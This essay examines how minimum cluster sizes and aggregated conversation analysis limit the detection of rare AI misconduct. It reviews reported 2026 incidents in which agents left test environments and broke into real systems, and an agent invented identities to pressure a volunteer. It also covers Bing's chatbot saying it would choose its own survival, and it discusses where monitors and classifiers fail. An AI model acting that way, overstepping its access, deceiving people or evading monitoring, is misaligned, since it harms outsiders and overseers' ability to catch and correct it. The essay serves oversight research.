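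The Oxford group looked more directly at Claude's conduct. It found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Users became more intellectually engaged when Claude was "eccentric". These are patterns across many conversations, so they don't show what the most eccentric conversation contained.

The Stanford group's results are mostly about users, but they show how much a rare lapse could matter. In more than half of the conversations, people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, they set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output before using it. This gave them some chance to catch mistakes, although some understood the output better than others.

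Before sharing the results, Anthropic's staff redacted or removed some of the clusters from open-ended questions:

| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The staff checked for privacy risks, safety risks and poor data quality. They shared most clusters about misuse with the groups but withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and they briefly explained each change. The Oxford figure excludes one question, which Anthropic removed entirely because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions.

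These removals are modest, and Anthropic's openness about them is useful. But the percentages cover only the clusters that reached human reviewers. Others had already been removed automatically because they were below the minimum size, and the appendix gives no figure for those. In all three studies, the clusters that staff altered or removed were larger than average, so the published percentages are of little use for estimating how much rare material was lost. Anthropic could publish how many clusters and conversations fell below the minimum, presumably without exposing anyone.

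The redactions also make the jailbreak explanation harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has good reason to withhold working methods of evading its safeguards, but outsiders need those details to tell whether Claude's alarming behavior came from the user or from the model.

Outsiders also get fewer chances to improve a question. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks, but Anthropic couldn't offer this to the outside groups because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Some questions that had worked well in the outside groups' WildChat trials produced misleading categories on Claude traffic.

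### Questions that produce false alarms

Besides missing misconduct, these studies can also report misconduct that didn't happen, because Claude answers a facet's question even when the conversation offers no basis for an answer. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a question about users' attitudes to running. If a user only wanted book recommendations, Claude might answer that the user dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity.

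The step that names the clusters can exaggerate further. Its instructions state a slight preference for clusters that "clearly describe harmful behavior". It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic says the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". It accepted this bias because the tool is meant to find real harms, and missing one seemed worse than raising a false alarm.

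The minimum cluster size does not protect against this kind of error. Suppose researchers asked, "How did the assistant serve its own interests in this conversation?" and gave Claude no way to answer "it didn't". Claude might count every offer of further help as an attempt to keep the user engaged. The resulting cluster could contain thousands of harmless conversations and easily meet the minimum, while a separate cluster of a few real cases would fall below it.

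A yes-or-no question is better, but it can still mislead when the behavior is rare. Suppose 25 of 250,000 conversations contain a real self-serving act, and Claude answers "yes" for all of them but also for 1 in 1,000 of the others. The published count would be about 275, eleven times the true number. With a minimum group size of 50, the 25 real cases alone would have been too few to publish, so the behavior would appear in the results only because of the mistakes.

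Anthropic suggests clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged, as an alternative to a "nothing notable" option. It strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from questions that force Claude to name a problem. Both measures reduce false alarms, but someone would still have to read the 275 conversations to find the 25.

### Common, uncommon and one-off conduct

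Aggregated studies are most reliable for common behavior, where a few labeling mistakes have little effect on the results and researchers can compare models. Huang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5 percent of subjective conversations, compared with 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of the gap may come from differences in what people used the models for, but labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Developers can use results like these to decide what to change in training.

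The studies can give useful warning of conduct found in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations. They have done so when researchers asked about the right kind of behavior and the method counted similar cases together. However, the rates are approximate and the explanations are informed guesses. If an explanation matters, as it does for "dominance" or the theft of API keys, someone needs to read at least a sample of the conversations.

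The studies provide almost no evidence about whether one-off behavior occurs. If one goal-revealing episode had occurred in each of these samples, the published results would almost certainly look the same. Huang and colleagues list the exclusion of rare interactions among their limitations, and add that conversations alone can never fully determine a model's underlying values.

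## How known alarming episodes came to light

Aggregated studies have not yet revealed a one-off episode, but several alarming ones became public in 2026 by other routes. In the best documented cases, AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests. The organizations running the tests could read the transcripts, so no minimum cluster size limited what they could see, but two of the cases still went unnoticed for weeks or months.

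The organizations' own reports are the main sources. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers break-ins by three Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report*. Details of the Australian case come from press coverage of statements by OpenAI and the government. The table also includes a 2023 case that arose in ordinary customer use.

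| Episode | What the model did | Kind of traffic | Who noticed | Time before the organization running the model knew | Did a minimum cluster size hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the company's systems | Internal evaluation | Hugging Face | 9 days | No, OpenAI could read the runs |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | An OpenAI agent got around restrictions and reached non-public files | Internal evaluation | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 days | No, OpenAI could read the runs |
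| Three organizations, from April 2026 | Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises | Evaluation with an outside partner | Anthropic, in a later review | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | No, Anthropic could read the runs |
| AISI tests, July 2026 | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations | Evaluation by AISI | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | No, AISI could read the runs |
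| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | The chatbot declared its love for a journalist and urged him to leave his wife | Customer use | The journalist | 2 days at most | No, the journalist had the transcript |

### Why discovery took so long

Hugging Face detected the July break-in with an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about a cybersecurity evaluation. A day later, OpenAI staff found that their agents had obtained credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced because of the attack.

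OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice a problem. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board, through which supposedly separate agents were exchanging notes. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an evaluation whose agents were using such a board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They shut the service down, but evaluations resumed two days later, and the leaders of incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board.

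Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, which seems fair. People had seen individual episodes in full detail, but the information either didn't reach the right people or didn't alarm them. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that in September OpenAI announced a process for employees to flag possible misbehavior by models. That process addresses the problem more directly than any change to a privacy rule would.

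The Medicare case went unnoticed because nobody had looked. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the agent's unauthorized access to a Medicare portal to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's account that it found the access while reviewing older training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government had not detected it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

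OpenAI then took another 30 days to notify the government. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts" in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. This part of the delay was unrelated to detection, but it affected when outsiders could learn of the case.

Anthropic found such episodes quickly once it looked for them. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began to review 141,006 evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Neither company had checked. The two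 victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

AISI found its incident much sooner. The agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped the tests within about an hour. But AISI acknowledges that it caught the behavior after the fact, through general security monitoring, and it had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

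The attack on Hugging Face led to OpenAI's review, which uncovered the Medicare case, and OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's. Without that attack, the other two cases might still be undiscovered, even though the owners of the transcripts were free to read them. This is strong evidence that access to transcripts is not enough, since someone also has to ask the right question about them.

### What a minimum would have done to the same episodes

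A minimum group size would probably have hidden most of these cases if they had occurred in customer traffic and the company had relied on aggregated analysis. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, or 1 in 23,501 of those it reviewed. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 customer conversations would contain about 11 cases. The chance of reaching the illustrative minimum of 50 would be practically zero, even if every case joined the same cluster.

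AISI's agents misbehaved far more often, in 10 of 122 runs (8 percent), but ten runs would still be too few to appear in the results. The runs also came from one organization, so they would have failed the requirement for distinct accounts no matter how often AISI repeated the test.

The Hugging Face attack was large enough to meet a minimum number of conversations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Aggregated analysis should be good at finding behavior this common, and might well have drawn attention to the message board if OpenAI had applied it to its own evaluations without an account minimum. But a business customer could run a similar swarm of agents from one account, and Clio would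 then drop a cluster made up of that swarm's runs, however large the cluster was.

Aggregated analysis would also have lost the details that investigators found most useful. A label such as "Break into an organization's systems during a security exercise" would fit all six of Anthropic's runs, but the three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the target was real in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An experimental model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Understanding what these models are trying to do requires knowing these differences, which are visible only in the transcripts.

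Even with the transcripts, the models' aims are open to dispute. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face because it might host material relevant to their assigned tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. They thought this explained the attack better than a wish to steal the answers.

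Anthropic saw no evidence that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own. AISI likewise attributes its agents' conduct to persistence with a hard task, though it says its evidence is mixed on whether they knew they were affecting real people. On a strict reading, these episodes may not reveal the models' own goals, because the test supplied the goal. But AISI's agent invented false identities and pressured a volunteer into approving malicious code, which nobody had asked it to do. Its willingness to deceive strangers to finish an exercise is at least evidence of how it weighs its task against other people's interests.

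### Bing's chatbot and the users who published their conversations

Customers can read their own conversations, so they can expose strange behavior without help from the provider. The best-known example dates from February 2023, a week after Microsoft introduced a chatbot in its search engine Bing. Kevin Roose, a columnist for The New York Times, talked to it for about two hours. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and tried to convince him that he was unhappily married. Roose published the full transcript two days later.

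Around the same time, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, published an exchange in which he asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him. He had earlier published its confidential instructions, and the chatbot found this through a web search. It told him that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own.

Both conversations are weak evidence that the chatbot had a stable aim. Roose had invited it to describe its "shadow self", a term for the hidden side of a personality, and it had reason to treat von Hagen as an opponent. Readers could take this into account because they could see what the users had written, which a cluster label such as "Chatbot expresses a wish to survive" would not have shown.

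The Bing case also shows that a minimum group size would not hide every alarming behavior. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges, explaining that very long ones could confuse the model. It said that about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages, which would be about 2,500 conversations in a sample of 250,000. If 1 in 50 of those had gone wrong in a similar way, there would have been about an even chance of having enough cases to meet a minimum of 50. The main difficulty would have been thinking to ask how the chatbot treated its users.

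Published conversations are a poor way to find quieter misconduct, because the user has to see what happened, recognize it as odd and be willing to make the conversation public. A declaration of love is hard to miss, but the treasurer whose assistant moved $240 and didn't mention it in its closing message would not have known there was anything to publish. Even if she had noticed, she might not have wanted to make her charity's accounts public.

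### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Some evidence supports the table's suggestion that alarming episodes happen mainly in tests, though this doesn't establish that minimum cluster sizes do little harm. Testers often remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and they set tasks that are very hard or, by mistake, impossible. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in one cybersecurity test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior it found.

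A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer episodes, because customers use these models far more than testers do. Suppose an agent oversteps in 1 in 1,000 test runs but only 1 in 100,000 customer runs. With a million customer runs a day (an invented figure), it would still overstep ten times a day.

The absence of known customer cases is also less informative than it looks. If 100 serious episodes had occurred in customer traffic and each had a 1 percent chance of coming to light, the chance that nobody would have heard of any of them is

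0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

So even a hundred episodes could easily be missing from a table like this one. AISI says there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", and no one has shown otherwise. But most of those who could report it are providers who see only part of their customers' traffic and users who may not notice such activity.

The known cases are also biased toward behavior that is easy to detect. Every 2026 case in the table involved an agent reaching other people's computers, which can set off security alerts, leave files behind or anger a victim. Someone searching old transcripts can also start by looking for signs that an agent used the internet when it shouldn't have. An assistant that slanted its product advice or quietly protected its own subscription would produce none of these signs.

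Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes a similar problem with reports of agents that leave their test environments. In the cases he discusses, the agents mostly got out to report that they had finished their work, so people found out. Agents that got out for other reasons might not have told anyone. The lack of such cases on record is therefore only weak evidence that they don't happen, though this argument doesn't show that they do.

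Companies also know about episodes that they have not made public. In September 2026, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an almost abandoned German wiki for software developers, and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers could do this without OpenAI's transcripts only because the agents had written on a public site that records every change.

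Later that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced disclosure rules and six new reports. All six came from training or evaluation, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, and OpenAI warned readers not to treat them as a measure of how often misbehavior occurs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of them to October 2025, almost a year before the public heard of it. The reports did not include the Medicare case, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests this was because the framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a slower track.

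The table is therefore a small selection even of what people inside the industry know. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. A complete log would reduce the bias from selective disclosure, but it would not include episodes in conversations that nobody at the company has examined.

### Customer traffic that providers cannot examine

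Providers publish much more about how they search their own tests than about how they search customer conversations. OpenAI describes a retrospective review of millions of training and evaluation runs. Anthropic gives the exact number of evaluation runs it searched, but its incident report gives no such figure for customer traffic. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how strongly the lack of known customer cases suggests that there were none.

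OpenAI searches some past ChatGPT conversations for misconduct by the model. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then consider whether something ChatGPT did was the cause. Because the judges examine each conversation before the company clusters the results to find common themes, this method could in principle pick out a single case. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain the kind of behavior it was looking for, so mood is a useful but fairly weak clue. Mood would not have led anyone to the treasurer's case, because the treasurer was perfectly satisfied.

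The search also covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who handle sensitive matters are plausibly more likely to refuse, which would make the excluded conversations different from those searched. An assistant with access to confidential accounts or medical files may also have more opportunities to do harm.

Even lowering the minimum cluster size to one would reveal nothing about customers with zero data retention agreements, because no transcripts remain to search. An automated check could examine a conversation in progress, but it would have to recognize the problem at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI found the April break-ins and the Medicare case only because the transcripts still existed by the time they knew what to look for.

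Even a provider that stores conversations may delete them too soon. If the companies had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the Medicare run would have been gone more than three weeks before OpenAI found it, and the April runs at least 54 days before Anthropic began its review. A 90-day rule would have saved the Medicare transcript and possibly some of the April ones. How long a company keeps transcripts can therefore matter more than its minimum cluster size, at least for behavior that nobody recognizes as a problem until later.

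A provider could require longer storage only for its most capable models, whose agents can do the most damage. This would allow later reviews where they are most valuable, while customers with strict confidentiality needs could still use a weaker model without storage. The drawbacks are considerable, since stored transcripts can leak and a hospital or law firm may be unable to accept the terms. Storage would also achieve little for agents if the provider couldn't link separate requests into one session, which Anthropic says it can't reliably do for its API.

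Developers cannot observe some uses of their models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack on its systems, the safety filters of commercial models blocked its requests. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, so that neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that only Hugging Face could have discovered any strange behavior by the model during the analysis.

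Customers may still keep logs that their provider lacks. AISI was using models from Anthropic and OpenAI when its staff noticed the agents' behavior, and it worked with both companies to investigate. A bank or hospital with good monitoring could do the same, even under a zero-retention agreement. The provider would then depend on the customer to notice the episode and report it with enough of the transcript to work out what the model was doing.

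## Tiered access and targeted review of flagged conversations

Anthropic applies no minimum cluster size when it runs Clio to find people who break its rules. In these safety runs, a small group of authorized staff can trace a result to the accounts behind it and read conversations. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the company could not otherwise act against the users responsible. The safety runs also cover some of the API traffic that the 2024 research left out, but not traffic from trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements.

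A provider that still holds the treasurer's conversation can therefore read it, whatever minimum group size it sets for research. But something has to direct a reviewer to that conversation, and the provider's rules have to let the reviewer open it.

### What the safety runs found

Clio's safety runs exposed several groups of users misusing Claude. Besides the network that wrote spam for search engines, one group sent the same elaborate prompt from many accounts to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't ban anyone for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these accounts because they were acting together. It also removed several accounts reselling access to Claude. In each case, designated members of the Trust and Safety team reviewed the suspicious cluster first. The company takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone.

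Anthropic also ran Clio when it didn't know what to expect. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer's desktop, and it analyzed a large sample of conversations in which Claude did this. Before the American elections that year, staff examined clusters about politics and voting. Most were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. A few led to further Clio runs, a limited reading of conversations and some bans. The bans were mostly for producing campaign material, which Anthropic's policies prohibit.

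Removing the minimum group size contributed little to these successes. Tamkin and colleagues describe the spam and role-play clusters as large and spread over many accounts, so they would probably have met any reasonable minimum. The resellers used only "several" accounts, so a research run might well have dropped their cluster. This is the only reported case where removing the minimum may have been decisive. The link to accounts mattered more, because without it Anthropic could have seen the spam but not stopped it.

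### Whether reviewers may look for the model's own misconduct

These cases all concern what users did. The monitoring of the computer-use launch comes closest to a search for misconduct by the model, since nobody knew how Claude would behave when controlling a mouse and keyboard. Tamkin and colleagues say that staff used the results to refine safety measures, understand the harms better and act against accounts. They mention no case in which Claude did something nobody had asked for.

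The rule about who may read conversations also focuses on what users do. Authorized staff may read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for violating its Usage Policy, which tells customers what they may do with Claude. The treasurer violated nothing, so a reviewer who followed that rule strictly would have no grounds to open her conversation. However, the Clio paper gives policy enforcement and "auditing safety infrastructure" only as examples of permitted purposes, and a search for misbehavior by the model could plausibly count as an audit. A company could settle the matter by listing the model's conduct as a separate reason for review.

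Anthropic does use Clio to study its own models. An online index of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, lists two such uses in an assessment of the model's welfare. Anthropic collected data on the emotional states the model seemed to express while outside partners were using it. It also looked for the kinds of Claude.ai conversation that draw positive or negative reactions from existing models. Clio can therefore be used to study a model in deployment, but these two uses concern typical reactions.

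OpenAI already flags its models' behavior in its internal traffic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's plans to give outside assessors access to its monitoring systems, the behaviors those systems have flagged, and the "misalignment monitoring records" from a training run. This work covers training and internal use. For customers' conversations, the nearest published equivalent is OpenAI's search for ChatGPT users whose mood worsened.

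### Who can see what

Anthropic gives different people different views of the same traffic. Since October 2026, they have included a METR team with "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

| Who | What they can see | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Totals and cluster descriptions | The clusters meet the minimum and pass review |
| Outside researchers in the 2026 pilot | The same results, before publication | Anthropic approves the study |
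| Anthropic's researchers | Aggregated results, with many chances to revise their questions | Legal and privacy staff approve the study |
| METR's embedded team | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff | An agreement with Anthropic |
| Authorized safety staff | Clusters of any size, the accounts behind them and conversations | The company has flagged the conversation, or has another permitted purpose |

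The outside researchers are barely a separate tier, because Anthropic published exactly the results it had given them. The next step up is very large, from aggregated results to full transcripts with the account attached. The only link between these two levels is that Anthropic passes aggregated data to its Safeguards team when a research study turns up misuse. A similar arrangement for strange model behavior would take little work, but it would pass on only clusters that had already met the minimum size.

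A middle tier would help more by letting authorized safety researchers see clusters below the minimum size, without links to accounts, after the usual audit for identifying details. In the hypothetical example, they would have seen the cluster of 30 self-serving acts from 28 accounts and could have asked a reviewer to open a few of the transcripts. The loss of privacy would be modest because only a few people, whom the company can hold to confidentiality, would see the descriptions. But a company has to judge each conversation separately to find a single episode like the treasurer's.

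### How many conversations people would have to read

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and in one per million, or ten a day, the model does something that suggests an aim of its own. An automated classifier reads every conversation, catches 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Each day it produces 8 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, reading them all takes about 2,500 hours.

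A second check, perhaps by a larger model that also receives the instructions and any tool output, can reduce this to a manageable number. If it keeps 90 percent of the true cases and 1 percent of the false alarms, about 7 true cases and 100 false alarms remain, which four full-time reviewers could read.

Let p be the frequency of the behavior, s₁ and s₂ the shares of true cases that the two checks keep, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of harmless conversations. The proportion of real cases among the conversations that people read is then

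p · s₁ · s₂ / (p · s₁ · s₂ + (1 − p) · f₁ · f₂),

which is about 7 percent here. After the first check alone, it would be 1 in 1,250.

An aggregated study of 250,000 conversations would almost never reveal behavior this rare. Targeted review has no comparable cutoff, though rarer behavior takes more work to find. At 1 case per 100 million conversations, the same system would flag one real case about every two weeks, and reviewers would read about 1,400 false alarms in that time.

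The screening is affordable for ordinary chats. At the 2024 prices that Tamkin and colleagues give, a small model could read 10 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each for about $3,250. If they were all agent runs of 50,000 tokens, screening would cost about $126,000 a day, and a company might screen only the agents with access to money, passwords or other people's computers.

The calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is probably true of some mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged résumés, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A larger model that read the whole conversation would probably recognize the game. But a well-written story about a machine that deceives its makers could fool both checks. If a tenth of the 10,000 false alarms were such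 stories, and the second check let half of them through, reviewers would face 590 false alarms a day instead of 100.

Catching 80 percent may also be optimistic. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 60 percent of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 percent in a cluster for unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These aren't exact catch rates, because some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable. Even so, the classifiers were looking for harms Anthropic already knew well. With a catch rate of 31 percent, reviewers in the example would receive fewer than three real cases a day and as many false alarms as they would at 80 percent.

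A company can easily measure false alarms because its reviewers read them, but it can't measure misses that way. The classifier in the example misses two cases a day among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would need to read about five million of them at random to find one.

### Reading the wrong people's conversations

At a hundred false alarms a day, strangers would read about 36,500 conversations a year in which the model did nothing wrong. A user who has 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 1 percent chance of having at least one of them read this way. Many people would accept that risk if they knew about it, but some users would face a much higher one. A security engineer or a novelist who writes about rogue machines might have several conversations read every year.

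Figures on bans give a rough idea of how often enforcement goes wrong. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024 and 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 (about 4 percent) succeeded. Anthropic therefore reversed about 0.14 percent of bans. The true share of mistakes could be much higher, because people who lose a free account may open another instead of appealing. Appeals also can't show how often a reviewer reads a customer's conversation and closes it, because the customer, unlike a banned user, will probably never find out.

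The extra reading would be small compared with what Anthropic already does. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day, though the company presumably imposed many of them without anyone reading a conversation.

A company can also make this kind of review less intrusive than review for enforcement. Banning a spammer requires knowing which account to close. A reviewer trying to understand why an assistant moved $240 needs the transcript, the instructions and the tool output, but not the treasurer's name or her charity's name. Software could remove both names before the reviewer opens the file, but it should keep the AI company's name, which the reviewer needs to recognize a self-serving act.

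Once only a hundred or so conversations remain, the company could also ask permission before reading them. People do agree to share more when asked. Under Anthropic's policy for Anthropic Interviewer, a tool for interviewing people about AI, study participants' data may go to outside researchers or even journalists. The treasurer would probably agree, since she would want to know where the money went. Some customers would refuse, probably most often those with the most confidential work. A company that relied only on consent would then know least about the settings where an assistant can do the most damage.

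### Misconduct that nobody thought to ask about

A classifier checks for the behavior its designers had in mind. They can ask a broader question, such as whether the assistant did anything its user would object to, but this produces more false alarms and still depends on the model's judgment. That judgment failed when Claude Opus 4.6 mistook cheating on a coding test for routine work.

Tamkin and colleagues describe a partial remedy. They had Claude score 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that existing classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed were the useful ones because they showed, for example, that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

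A company could do the same with a general question about the assistant's conduct. If the answers looked bad for a cluster where the specific classifiers had flagged nothing, the company would have found a gap. But the method compares averages, so it would miss a single case, just as aggregated analysis does. It also treats Claude's scores as correct, so both measures would miss any kind of misconduct Claude doesn't recognize. Targeted review therefore can't replace the security alerts and attentive outsiders that revealed several of the known incidents.

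### The dispute over reporting users to the police

After a classifier correctly flags an account, people still have to decide how to respond. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged an 18-year-old in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, while others doubted the case met the standard for doing so. The company's leaders banned the account but decided not to tell the authorities. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

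OpenAI's standard for reporting an account was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*. The company said it had seen no credible or imminent planning. Later that month it told Canada's minister for AI that it would report the same account under its current rules, which allow more flexibility to report users who don't mention a target, a method or a time. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the user opened a second account after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only later.

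The system found the account among a vast number of others, and people read it eight months before the attack, so neither a classifier nor a minimum group size was at fault. The people who read it disagreed about what the rule required, and the rule set a standard of certainty that a transcript can rarely meet. Reviewers of a model's conduct would face similar disagreements. They might disagree, for example, about whether the treasurer's missing $240 was a misread cell or self-preservation, and the company would need to decide in advance how much evidence justifies a full investigation.

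The case became widely known only because an attack followed, so it is a poor guide to how strict the old rule should have been. Judging the rule fairly also requires knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI declined to report where no attack followed. Without that number, the rule may look worse than it was.

Public pressure has nevertheless been almost all for more reporting. Canada's justice minister threatened legislation, and the minister for AI asked OpenAI to review cases it had already flagged. British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's claims that OpenAI failed to warn the police and never delivered the reforms it had promised. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown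 warned that wider rules would flag more innocent users. He recalled that automatic reports of child abuse images had implicated parents who photographed their child in the bath.

In the example with 10 million conversations, a wider trigger would greatly increase the number of harmless conversations that reviewers read. Suppose the company loosens its classifier so that it catches 95 percent of real cases instead of 80 percent, but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other conversations instead of 0.1 percent. With the same second check, reviewers would find between one and two more real cases a day and read 900 more harmless conversations, or about 670 for each additional case. That may be justified if it stops a murder, but it is harder to justify if the additional cases are mostly minor, such as an assistant reformatting a table without asking.

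OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, by its own count. Bot Mutiny (2026) notes in *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is finding more dangerous people or reporting more harmless ones. Anthropic has disclosed even less about its rule. Markus Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. In one of them, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive, so the company had a personal stake in the case it was judging.

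With misconduct by the model, the greater danger is probably a trigger so narrow that it almost never fires. A company has little to gain from discovering that its assistant took a customer's money, and the customer may not know that she has anything to complain about. A company could address concerns that its trigger is too narrow or too broad by publishing its criteria and, for each quarter, how many conversations its classifier flagged, how many of those a person read, and how many turned out to be real problems.

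The police dispute also matters for what users will tell an assistant. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some people may find a system like Clio invasive and lose trust in the product. Anthropic responded by publishing how the tool works and consulting civil liberties experts, who raised the question of government access to the data. This doesn't show whether people hold back, but someone who is angry or in despair has an obvious reason to do so if a reviewer might call the police. Reviewers who look only at the assistant's behavior are less of a threat if the company forbids them to report users' minor violations. It could hardly forbid them to report a credible plan to kill someone, so review of the assistant would never be completely separate from enforcement against users.

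Flagging also affects how long evidence lasts. OpenAI was still able to give the Canadian police information about the account eight months after banning it. If a company keeps flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones, reviewers can return to them when they learn more. Conversations that no classifier flagged at the time would still be deleted on the ordinary schedule.

### What outsiders can check

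Academics and civil society groups were already asking for access to this data in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues cite Gabriel Nicholas's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), which calls for researchers to have access to AI usage data, and *The role of governments in increasing interconnected post-deployment monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), which would involve governments in monitoring released systems. Two years later, three research groups have received aggregated results from Anthropic, and the American government has encouraged outside evaluation through a voluntary accord. Neither the results nor the accord lets outsiders search for a single strange conversation.

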